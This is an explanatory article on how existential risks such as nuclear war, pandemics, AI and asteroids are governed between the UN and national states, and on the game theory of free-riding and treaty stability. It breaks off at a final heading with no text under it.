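# Existential Risk and the Division of Roles Between the United Nations and National Governments

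## What is existential risk, and who is responsible for preventing it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and large asteroids. Most of these dangers would cross every border, and several come from things that governments own, fund or license, such as arsenals, laboratories and computing centres. National governments, which make laws, raise taxes and command armies, share responsibility for preventing these risks with the United Nations (UN), an organisation of 193 member states. The UN gives governments a place to agree on common rules but has few means of enforcing them.

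### What the terms mean

The related term "global catastrophic risk" has a lower threshold. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses it for any risk that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The paper calls a risk existential if it has plausible pathways to extinction or to "the drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress".

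A supervolcanic eruption is a global catastrophic risk. Its ash and gas would dim the sun, harvests would fail and hundreds of millions of people might starve, but the survivors could probably rebuild. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war could be either, depending on how many weapons countries fired, how much the smoke cut food production, and whether the survivors ever recovered.

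That last condition weakens the definition, because nobody can know in advance whether a loss will be permanent. Rhodes and Kemp suggest treating a global collapse as the lower bound of existential risk, because no one knows how a collapse would unfold in a world that still had weapons of mass destruction. Someone more confident of recovery would classify the same collapse as only a global catastrophe.

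In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the leading approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of future value rather than by extinction. They trace this definition to the utilitarian view that total well-being is what counts, the transhumanist view that technology should carry people beyond present human limits, and the longtermist view that people in the far future deserve great weight now. Under such a definition, a peaceful world that never developed much further might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died in it. Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not hold these values, and that researchers who speak for humanity should not build them into their central term. Limiting the term to extinction, however, would leave out a permanent worldwide tyranny or a collapse without recovery. The choice of definition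 makes little difference for most practical purposes, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics are grave dangers under any of them. It would matter more if a government proposed to sacrifice people now living for the sake of a distant future.

Officials also use the term loosely. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the organisation's future that described the power to spread large-scale disinformation as an existential risk. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) otherwise welcomed the report but thought this was clearly a misuse of the phrase.

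### How the UN is built, and where its authority stops

The UN's founders were thinking of one kind of catastrophe, war. The paper *Global governance and global catastrophic risks* recounts their belief that states acting together could avoid another on the scale of the Second World War. People now create a wider range of dangers, but the United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, still ties the organisation's strongest powers to "international peace and security". A government that wants to use those powers against a pandemic or a runaway technology has to show that the danger falls under that phrase.

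Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, commission studies and make recommendations. A recommendation creates no legal duty in itself, so a government can vote for one and then do nothing. The Assembly must refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security that requires action, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. It has firmer authority over money, because it approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, and a member that falls two full years behind normally loses its vote. The Assembly could therefore fund an office to study catastrophic risks, but it could not order a state to close a dangerous laboratory.

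The Security Council has fifteen members, and under Article 25 all UN members agree to accept and carry out its decisions. To impose sanctions or authorise force, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The Council has occasionally made general rules. Resolution 1540 of 2004, which Rhodes and Kemp include among the defences against biological and chemical attack, requires every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

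Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. The Charter does not list these matters. Opponents of outside inspection of a national laboratory can argue that its safety rules are a domestic matter, while supporters can argue that an escaped virus could spread to other countries. The protection weakens when a state accepts an international obligation on a subject, because its conduct on that subject then concerns the other parties too.

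The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff but has no authority over governments. Article 99 of the UN Charter gives the Secretary-General one significant political right, which is to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. The Secretary-General can use it to put a neglected danger before the Council's fifteen member governments even if none of them wanted to raise it, but those governments decide what to do about it.

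Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization, do much of the technical work. Each has its own founding treaty, members and budget. Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter provide for agreements that link the agencies to the UN, and the UN may recommend ways to co-ordinate their work, but the Secretary-General cannot instruct the WHO as a minister instructs a department. The agencies' narrow mandates add to the difficulty. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the International Telecommunication Union, which regulates radio infrastructure, among other things. It has held yearly meetings on AI since 2017, but efforts to give it a larger role in governing the internet have met resistance.

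Governments can bind themselves by treaty where the UN cannot compel them. UN bodies often draft the text and host the negotiations, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, usually after each has ratified it under its own constitution. *Reducing the risks of Nuclear War* (Zielinski, 2023) reports that 190 parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons have promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined and so are not bound by it. Rules on solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, have the same gap. In 2010, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that amounts to a moratorium on large projects, but it does not bind them. The United States, which Rhodes and Kemp consider one of the most likely developers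 of the technology, is not a party to the convention.

Governments could widen the UN's powers by amending the Charter, but that too requires consent. Under Article 108, two thirds of the members must ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

### Where the law places the duty to act

International documents on disaster give the state the main responsibility. The clearest statement is in the *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015), which governments negotiated and the UN General Assembly endorsed. Its guiding principles begin: "Each State has the primary responsibility to prevent and reduce disaster risk". Under the framework, states are to do so partly by co-operating with one another, and international bodies are to support national efforts, above all in poorer countries. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR),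 which helps governments carry out the framework, adds that the state should share the work with local government, business and others.

The Sendai Framework is soft law, meaning governments agreed to it but it is not legally binding. It sets seven global targets, including lower death rates from disasters, but no quotas for individual countries.

Whether the Sendai Framework covers existential risks is debatable. It applies to rare as well as frequent disasters, from natural or man-made hazards and from related technological and biological ones. On that basis, UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study mainly of biotechnology and AI, places existential risk within the framework. Rhodes and Kemp describe both the framework and UNDRR as geared to natural hazards below the catastrophic scale, and they question whether either has the mandate for more. The framework's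 wording favours UNDRR's reading, while Rhodes and Kemp base their doubt on where the effort has gone. The paragraph on scope does not mention war, so the framework is poorly suited to nuclear risk in any case.

A stronger source of duty is customary international law, which consists of rules that grow out of the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. These rules bind states without any signature. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The court answered in July 2025 with *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts as only its fifth unanimous advisory opinion. An advisory opinion is not itself binding, as the news report *Climate justice* (2025) pointed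 out, but the treaties and customary rules that the judges interpreted do bind states.

The central rule is a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, in which the tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The International Court of Justice has applied the rule to the climate. The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, measured by both probability and severity, even if the harm comes from many countries at once and no single source would matter alone. Each state must then act with due diligence, which is a standard of effort rather than result. In practice, a government needs legislation, administrative procedures and working enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies. It must also assess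 risks beforehand and sometimes notify and consult other states.

States must take greater care when harm is more likely or more serious, and a rich state must do more than a poor one. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when there are plausible signs of danger.

The Court held that states have a duty to co-operate as well as a duty of prevention. They need not conclude treaties, but they must try in good faith to reach some suitable form of collective action. A state outside the climate treaties still has both duties. If it does not co-operate in a way equivalent to treaty members, it carries the "full burden" of showing that its policies meet both duties. The most obvious state to which this could apply is the United States, which left the Paris Agreement on climate change in January 2026.

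The Court also held that states owe these duties to all other states, so any state may complain of a breach. A state that has suffered no damage can ask only that the offender stop, give assurances and compensate the victims. A state that wants compensation for itself must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between a particular wrongful act and its own loss. The judges thought this link harder to prove for climate damage than for local pollution, but possible. Any such claim also needs a court whose jurisdiction the accused state has accepted. Compensation would be almost useless after an existential catastrophe, because both a payer and a recipient would have to survive. Of the legal consequences that the Court listed, only the duties to perform the obligation, stop the breach and not repeat it could do much good against existential risk.

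It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends beyond greenhouse gases. Requiring more care for more severe harms would suit improbable but enormous dangers. But the opinion concerns the environment, and a lawyer would have to argue by analogy to apply it to an AI system or a laboratory virus. Before the opinion, Rhodes and Kemp judged it highly uncertain how the customary rule would apply to solar geoengineering, and thought the rule unlikely to deter a state from going ahead. The duty has been clearer since 2025, but a government determined to ignore it is little more likely to be punished than before. The judges wrote that international law has "an important but ultimately limited role" in solving the climate problem.

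### Which body covers which risk

In their 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp listed the treaties, organisations and expert networks for each hazard and noted what was missing. Most of what they found still holds at the end of 2026, with some changes. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and later that year the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.

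| Risk | Main body or treaty | What it may require of states |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty; International Atomic Energy Agency | Parties must negotiate towards disarmament; parties without nuclear weapons must not acquire them and must accept inspection |
| Natural pandemics | WHO; International Health Regulations | States must report serious outbreaks and build the capacity to respond |
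| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Parties must not develop, make or keep them; there is no inspection system |
| Advanced AI | No UN treaty; UN scientific panel and dialogue | Nothing binding |
| Climate change | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change; Paris Agreement | Parties must submit successive national plans and make their best efforts to carry them out |
| Solar geoengineering | Decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity | Nothing binding |
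| Asteroid impact | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space; expert networks | Nothing binding; space agencies share data by choice |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientific associations and observatories | Nothing |

Rhodes and Kemp concluded that international law covers several of the hazards, usually without clear means of enforcement, and barely covers others. They found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or co-ordinate the response to them.

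The amount of law on a hazard was a poor guide to the protection it gave. Climate change had some of the most elaborate institutions of any hazard in the survey. But governments built them around average outcomes, and Rhodes and Kemp found no dedicated mechanism for responding rapidly if part of the climate system neared a tipping point, beyond which change becomes hard to stop. Asteroid defence has little law behind it, but they thought its arrangements for detection and warning worked reasonably well. Similar treaties can also have very unequal support. At the time of the survey, the organisation behind the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and an inspection system, while a three-person unit served the ban on biological weapons.

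The effort devoted to each risk also does not match its probability. By the estimates that Rhodes and Kemp cite, a super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group that plans deflection missions, while super-volcanoes have mainly volunteers and research institutes. Part of the explanation may be that engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, but nobody knows how to stop an eruption. That would justify spending less on preventing eruptions, but it strengthens the case for food reserves and emergency plans, and the survey found that general disaster arrangements are unlikely to be adequate for those either.

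These judgements come from two researchers, who described their maps as representative, not exhaustive. They could not assess, for example, how far intelligence agencies share warnings of new dangers.

The Secretary-General's 2021 report tried to fill the gap at the centre by proposing a laboratory to study future trends, a special envoy for future generations, a report on global risks every five years and an emergency platform that would bring leaders together in a major crisis. As finm and ab noted at the time, these were proposals to the member states, and none was certain to survive. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is soft law.

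### How often UN documents mention existential risk

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) examined how documents in the UN Digital Library discuss existential risks. Of 97 mentions, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned all other dangers or existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson inferred that the UN was paying too little attention to the non-nuclear threats. They urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and super-volcanic eruptions, much as states already act on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

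The count is fair evidence about the words diplomats and officials used. In a very large archive, they seldom wrote about threats to humanity's survival as a class, and when they used such language they mostly meant nuclear weapons. This has some importance because an organisation without that category is unlikely to compare such dangers or make anyone responsible for all of them.

The count is much weaker evidence about effort. Boyd and Wilson's own model of good practice, the work on near-Earth objects, concerns a danger that rarely appears in it. Climate change has a framework convention, yearly conferences and a scientific panel, and officials can write a great deal about it without using the word "existential". The count also gives a passing phrase in a speech the same weight as a resolution, and it depends on which phrases the researchers search for. The 67 mentions of nuclear war don't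 show that anyone is safer from it. Staff, budgets and binding obligations would be better measures of effort, though harder to collect across so many organisations.

The figures are also out of date. They predate the Secretary-General's 2021 report and the 2025 climate opinion, in which the International Court of Justice called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions". A new search would find more mentions, including the sentence about disinformation, and probably a smaller share of them about nuclear war.

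## Why does it pay a state to leave prevention to others?

If one country lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, every other country becomes safer too, including those that paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others, which economists call free-riding. Ignorance or bad faith may explain some decisions to spend nothing on prevention, but free-riding is a simpler explanation. It can lead even a government that understands a danger is grave, and says so at the UN, to spend nothing on it. The strength of the incentive depends on the danger, how many states share it, and how unequal those states are.

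### Survival as a global public good

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and its supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying it. The economist Scott Barrett uses star-gazing as an example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower does not reduce another's, and if a town dims its lights, everyone nearby gets a better view.

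A lower risk of extinction has both features on a world scale. If one country deflected an asteroid, people in countries that had paid nothing would survive too, at no extra cost to the country that paid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called reductions in existential risk global public goods in an early article and again in 2013. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, an online discussion that quotes the early article, contains an objection to comparing these risks with an overused common resource. People usually protect a common resource by giving it an owner or manager who limits its use, as when a government licenses fishing boats, but nobody can limit who benefits from a lower risk of extinction.

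Within a country, the state deals with free-riding by compelling people to contribute. It taxes them to pay for an army and prosecutes those who evade the tax. As Barrett points out, no international body has equivalent powers, and the UN cannot levy taxes.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, applies this reasoning to extinction in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argues that each government can hope others will pay for safer laboratories, disease surveillance and controls on advanced AI. The people with most at stake are not yet born, so they cannot vote for protection or pay for it.

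Suppose a disease surveillance programme costs 10 billion dollars and averts 40 billion dollars in expected losses around the world. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the programme might achieve this by cutting the chance of a 40-trillion-dollar pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point. The world as a whole would gain a net 30 billion dollars.

A state that would bear 5 percent of the losses gains only 2 billion dollars from the programme. If it paid the whole bill, it would be 8 billion dollars worse off, so it declines. A state that would bear 25 percent of the losses gains 10 billion dollars and would break even if it paid the whole bill. If no state has a larger share than that, none has a reason to pay alone, and the programme may go unfunded.

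States could still share the cost. Two states that each bore 15 percent of the losses would each gain 6 billion dollars from the programme. If they split the cost, each would pay 5 billion and come out 1 billion ahead, and neither could drop out without ending the programme. Barrett thinks states will probably co-ordinate in this way when a project is all or nothing. His examples are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory set up under a 1953 treaty, and ITER, an international fusion reactor. Neither would have been likely to repay a country that built it alone.

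Sometimes one country gains enough from prevention to pay for it alone. According to Barrett, the United States stood to gain more from a polio vaccine than the vaccine cost to develop. Tropical diseases are a harder case, because rich countries gain little from preventing them and the countries that suffer most are poor. Barrett quotes an estimate that 10 percent of global research funds in 2000 went towards the 90 percent of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Existential risks should attract more money in this respect, because they threaten rich countries too.

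### Three ways in which national efforts combine

When a programme has a fixed price, it doesn't matter which country pays. With other dangers, it matters how countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules, under which everyone's protection depends on the sum of all efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Barrett applied the same distinction to global dangers in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary published by Resources.

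Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever country emits it. Success therefore requires most of the large emitters to take part. When Barrett wrote, soon after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, the United States and China were the largest, and he put neither above a quarter of the total. A small state is tempted to stay out because its absence has little effect on the result. If only a few countries act, factories that burn a lot of fuel may move to countries that don't, which would cancel part of the gain.

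Whether a disease is eradicated depends on the country that makes the weakest effort. When the campaign against smallpox began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also gained from eradication, because they could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the virus could have spread again, whatever other countries had spent.

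Eradication therefore needs every country, including the poorest and those at war. One advantage it has over cutting emissions is that each country gains by doing its part as long as all the others do theirs. A country is more likely to fail through weakness or disorder than through free-riding, and richer states have good reason to pay for its campaign. But money may not be enough. Barrett doubted that the world could have eradicated smallpox after Somalia's government fell in 1991.

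Containing engineered viruses is somewhat like eradicating smallpox. Strict laboratory rules in nearly every country would not protect the world from an escape in the one country without them. But a government may have military or commercial reasons to keep a dangerous laboratory open, whereas no government wanted smallpox among its own people.

One successful mission could save everyone from an asteroid, so the world needs only one country with the necessary rockets and engineers to act. Barrett imagines that astronomers find a massive asteroid due to strike in 25 years. He is confident that someone would pay for a mission to stop it, since a single country would gain by doing so even without help.

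Hirshleifer found that, compared with goods for which everyone's efforts add up, undersupply is milder when the weakest effort decides the outcome and worse when the best effort does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this theory in experiments in which players chose in turn. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives a political reason to expect the same from governments: leaders would rather another capable country paid.

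These views are easier to reconcile if we consider how certain the danger is. In Barrett's example, the asteroid will definitely hit, so any space power would gain far more from the mission than it cost. But most spending on asteroid defence has to come earlier, on telescopes and test flights, when an impact in the next century is very unlikely. Each country then expects a much smaller benefit and can more safely wait for another to pay.

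Hirshleifer also used his theory to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, anyone could be the weakest link whose failure ruins the whole effort. This gives some hope for the response to a catastrophe, but prevention happens earlier, when a government can seldom see that its own neglect would be decisive.

A single danger can involve all three rules. In a pandemic, one country's failure to report an outbreak may expose everyone, one laboratory's vaccine may protect everyone, and the number of doses available depends on the combined output of many factories. A government whose research hardly matters might therefore still be indispensable for reporting outbreaks. A single judgement about whether the world co-operates on pandemics would miss these differences.

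### How many states will stay in a treaty

Barrett considers climate change the hardest of these problems, because no single project can solve it and each country gains by holding back even when others act. States are free to stay out of a climate treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must prefer staying in to leaving. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) shows how many members such a treaty can have.

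Suppose the world has 195 identical states, and each can either make an effort at prevention or not. An effort has a cost *c* of 2.5 for the state that makes it and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b* of 1. A state that makes the effort ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had not, whatever the others do, because it receives the benefit of their efforts in either case. Without a treaty, no state acts and each gets 0. If all 195 acted, each would receive 195 in benefits at a cost of 2.5, for a net gain of 192.5.

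Suppose some of the states form a treaty, and its members jointly choose whatever is best for the group. With *k* members, each effort brings the group *kb* in benefits and costs *c*, so the members act only if *kb* is at least *c*. Two members would not act, because 2 is less than 2.5, but three would.

With three members, each receives 3 and contributes 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other two would no longer find the effort worthwhile and would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5, so it stays.

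In a treaty with four members, each receives 4 and pays 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If one leaves, the other three carry on, and the state that left does better because it receives 3 without paying anything. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member of a treaty of three. A treaty of 195 has the same weakness, because a state that left would gain 194 instead of 192.5.

The result changes greatly if an effort costs 150 while *b* remains 1. Members then act only if there are at least 150 of them. With exactly 150 members, each receives a benefit of 150, equal to its cost, and the model assumes that an indifferent state stays in. If one left, the other 149 would stop acting. An outsider already receives 150 at no cost and would net only 1 as the 151st member, so it does not join.

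| Cost of an effort | Members | Each member keeps | Each outsider gets | World total | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 577.5 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 770 | No |
| 2.5 | 195 | 192.5 | No outsiders | 37,537.5 | No |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 6,750 | Yes |
| 150 | 195 | 45 | No outsiders | 8,775 | No |

When the cost of effort is low, each state would gain 192.5 from full cooperation, but the stable treaty has three members and achieves about 1.5 percent of the possible total gain. When the cost is high, more than three quarters of the world's states join, but each state would gain only 45 from full cooperation. A treaty of all 195 states would be stable only if the cost were above 194, and each state would then gain less than 1.

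A treaty deters a member from leaving only if the others would stop their prevention efforts when it left. If prevention demands little of each state, a few members are enough to make it worthwhile, so the others carry on when one leaves. If it demands a great deal, it is worthwhile only when almost every state takes part, so the others would stop if any member left.

Barrett concluded from the model that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, as the economist Mancur Olson had conjectured, but that "small" might mean two countries for one problem and 200 for another. He also concluded that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had already examined two other models. In both, when many countries shared the resource, treaties did little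 to improve on what states would have done anyway.

Large treaties still have value. In the table, the treaty of 150 produces almost twelve times as much for the world as the treaty of three. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that, oddly, an invention that makes prevention cheaper can shrink a treaty and leave the world worse off. Few people would expect real inventions to do this, which is a reason to examine the model's assumptions closely.

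One assumption is that every unit of effort costs the same. An account of Barrett's theory published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example in which cutting pollution becomes steadily more expensive. Without a treaty, each of ten countries makes some cuts for its own benefit, and the total gain is 38,000. The stable treaty again has three members, which cut three times as much as before and raise the total gain to 57,200. Each member gains 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. Full cooperation would yield a total of 200,000. The result of three members is fragile, because other formulas for costs and benefits can give any number from none to all. However, the FAO account describes as robust the conclusion that a treaty can do little when a great many countries share the problem.

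Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol, the agreement that protects the ozone layer, fits this theory even though almost every country has joined it. The benefits of banning ozone-destroying chemicals were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The treaty therefore added less than its membership suggests, though it still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside it, which it did partly with trade penalties.

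Barrett also distinguishes free-riding, where a state never joins a treaty, from cheating, where it joins and then breaks its promise. The worst a cheat can do to the other members is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter them from cheating. Even if every government kept its promises, the treaty in the first example would still have only three members, because governments can choose not to join.

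### Whether larger treaties can hold

Karp and Simon question the pessimism about large treaties. They show that a stable treaty can be of any size, even when the potential gains are large, if the cost of each further cut starts to rise more slowly at some point. Earlier economists had relied on formulas in which this cost rises at a steady or accelerating rate, which ordinary economic theory does not require. With such costs, and benefits proportional to the total cut, Karp and Simon prove that a stable treaty never has more than three members.

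One explanation is that whether a state gains by joining depends on how existing members respond. The state loses by making cuts it would not have made alone, but it gains if the others do much more because it joined. When a new technology is worthwhile only above a certain number of members, one more member can lead the whole group to adopt it.

Karp and Simon illustrate this with a choice of power stations. In a numerical example of their model, a country that replaces coal with gas halves its emissions at a cost of 0.6, and one that switches to solar power eliminates them at a cost of 5.35. Eliminating one country's emissions is worth 1 to every country. A treaty with nine members would choose gas, because each member's move from gas to solar would cost another 4.75 and be worth only 4.5 to the group. Ten members would choose solar, because each move would then be worth 5. Each of the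 ten gains 4.65 after costs. A member that left would gain only 4.5, because the other nine would go back to gas, so it stays. Without gas as an alternative, the stable treaty would have six members.

However, the ten-member treaty depends on exact figures. If solar power cost 5.55 instead of 5.35, each member would keep 4.45 and do better by leaving. Only a treaty of two countries using gas would then be stable, and that treaty is also possible at the lower cost. Karp and Simon acknowledge this sensitivity. In another of their examples, the cost of each further cut rises in a straight line up to a point and then more gently. For a treaty of all *N* states to be stable, the line must become at least (*N* − 2)² times flatter at that point, which is 37,249 times for 195 states.

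Karp and Simon have shown that large, valuable treaties are possible in principle, so nobody should dismiss a treaty just because the standard formulas predict failure. They have not shown that such treaties are likely. Their work suggests looking for technologies that become attractive once enough countries adopt them.

Another challenge to Barrett's result is that governments deal with each other repeatedly. A state that leaves prevention to others this year may find them unwilling to help next year. Suppose all states agree to make an effort as long as everybody does, and to stop for ever if anyone fails. If they care enough about the future, this threat can keep any number of them cooperating. In the FAO's ten-country example and others like it, the threat works even if states value next year's benefits only half as much as this year's.

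This threat is weak because no state would want to carry it out. After one state had failed, all of them would be better off forgiving it and starting again. They know this in advance, so the threat deters no one. Barrett therefore considers a milder punishment, in which the offender makes amends by acting alone for a period while the others stop, and then everyone resumes.

With *b* at 1 and *c* at 2.5, this works in a group of three. The two states that punish the offender each receive 1 during the punishment, but would receive only 0.5 if they forgave it at once. In a group of four, each punishing state would receive 1 by punishing and 1.5 by forgiving, so it would forgive, and the limit is again three. The FAO account uses other formulas but reaches a similar conclusion, that once states can renegotiate, large groups can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are modest.

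This argument assumes that governments always take the bargain that suits them all best. Real governments may punish out of anger or to protect a reputation for firmness, and they can use penalties that harm them less than abandoning the treaty's purpose would. Barrett also says little about how much a larger group could achieve with less than full cooperation. For an existential risk, though, the threat to stop acting is especially hard to believe, because the states that carried it out would expose themselves to the same catastrophe. Researchers have used threshold experiments to test whether the prospect of a shared disaster is enough by itself to keep people cooperating.

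### States large enough to pay alone

Barrett assumes 195 identical states, but real states are very unequal. A small state might reasonably ignore a danger that a very large state would pay to reduce on its own. Barrett thinks such differences help in supplying public goods, and economists have studied their effects since the 1960s.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy. Each benefits from the other's army. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it would buy more defence than Little Atlantis if each stood alone. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis already receives more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it spends nothing and Big Atlantis pays for everything. In a more realistic version, in which free protection leaves each ally with more money to spend, Little Atlantis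 contributes something but still less than its share.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on the fourteen members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) that had armed forces, using 1964 figures. The United States, which had the largest economy, spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, which had the smallest, spent 1.7 percent. Across all fourteen, the correlation between a country's rank by size of economy and its rank by share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. It remained statistically significant after they allowed for differences in income per person. They also reported evidence from the UN that larger members carried more than their proportional share.

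The American contribution was more striking because the Soviet Union threatened the United States less than it threatened the European allies, as Zeckhauser later recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*. But one year's figures for fourteen countries are limited evidence, and the United States had commitments outside NATO that raised its spending. Portugal, the second-smallest economy in the group, spent 7.7 percent, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Since the Cold War ended, defence spending has departed markedly from the pattern the theory predicts.

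Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually had a better bargaining position than large ones, despite being weaker. A large state has more to lose by withholding its own contribution, and less to gain from the small contribution it might extract. If the United States had threatened to disarm unless Europe paid more, few would have believed the threat, because the damage might have been irreversible. Few would believe a space power that threatened to let an asteroid hit the Earth, for the same reason.

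A willing large state provides less protection than the world needs, because it pays only while its own benefit exceeds the cost. The state that bears 25 percent of the losses would break even on the surveillance programme at 10 billion dollars. It would refuse to pay 15 billion, even though the world would still gain a net 25 billion. Olson and Zeckhauser found this undersupply even in alliances where the largest member paid almost everything.

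Existential risks are so severe, however, that a state's own interest may justify heavy spending. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 percent of national income a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. If that is roughly right, free-riding cannot fully explain why large states spend so little. Part of the reason must lie within governments, whose leaders may not expect to be in office when the benefits arrive. The calculation also assumes that the money would reduce the risk, and a state's spending on safety may achieve little if it or its rivals are making the danger worse.

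### When a state gains from creating the danger

In the examples so far, every state wants the danger reduced, and the difficulty is deciding who should pay. In an arms race, a state gains an advantage over its rivals by increasing the danger. Suppose a new weapon adds 40 billion dollars to the world's expected losses. A state that bears 5 percent of those losses loses 2 billion dollars. If it values the advantage at 6 billion, building the weapon gains it a net 4 billion, while the rest of the world bears the other 38 billion in losses.

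In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh separates the two problems by treating the probability of extinction as the result of two stocks, one of dangerous capabilities and one of defences. Free-riding keeps the stock of defences too small, because each government hopes to benefit from what others build. Profit and strategic advantage make the stock of dangerous capabilities grow too fast. Leigh sees both problems in AI and biotechnology, where companies and states can keep much of the reward for a powerful new capability but little of the benefit from a new safeguard.

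Free-riding and arms races need different remedies. States can overcome free-riding by sharing costs, as they did with CERN, or by relying on one rich country to pay. Neither would stop an arms race, because a state that expects to gain from a weapon already has a reason to spend its own money on it. It will give the weapon up only if it receives something at least as valuable, such as reliable restraint by its rivals. A state big enough to pay for asteroid defence alone may also be among those with the most to gain from a larger arsenal.

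Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that allies keep larger armies when they distrust each other or have wars of their own to fight, and that the alliance may end up with more forces as a result. Forces built for private advantage partly correct the shortage among allies who share too little of the burden, but they add to the danger between rivals with weapons that could destroy them both.

The distinction is not always sharp, since an economist could describe restraint as an effort in Barrett's model and count the lost advantage as part of its cost. But in that model the cost of an effort is the same whatever other states do, while in a race the cost of restraint depends heavily on them. A state that stops work on a weapon while its rival continues may be left defenceless. If the rival stops too, the state may no longer want the weapon, in which case both sides mainly need reassurance. Or it may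 see a chance to get ahead in secret, in which case they also need a way to detect cheating.

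## Does the threat of catastrophe make people cooperate?

States are tempted to free-ride when each extra effort makes everyone only a little safer, because a state that holds back hardly notices the difference. Some dangers may instead bring disaster only once emissions, or some other pressure, pass a threshold. In that case, the effort that keeps the world just below the threshold is worth as much as avoiding the whole disaster. Researchers have used laboratory games to test whether fear of crossing a threshold makes people cooperate when nobody can compel them. It usually does if the players know exactly where the threshold lies and the cost of avoiding it is moderate. Cooperation is much less reliable when they know only roughly where it lies.

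### From free-riding to coordination

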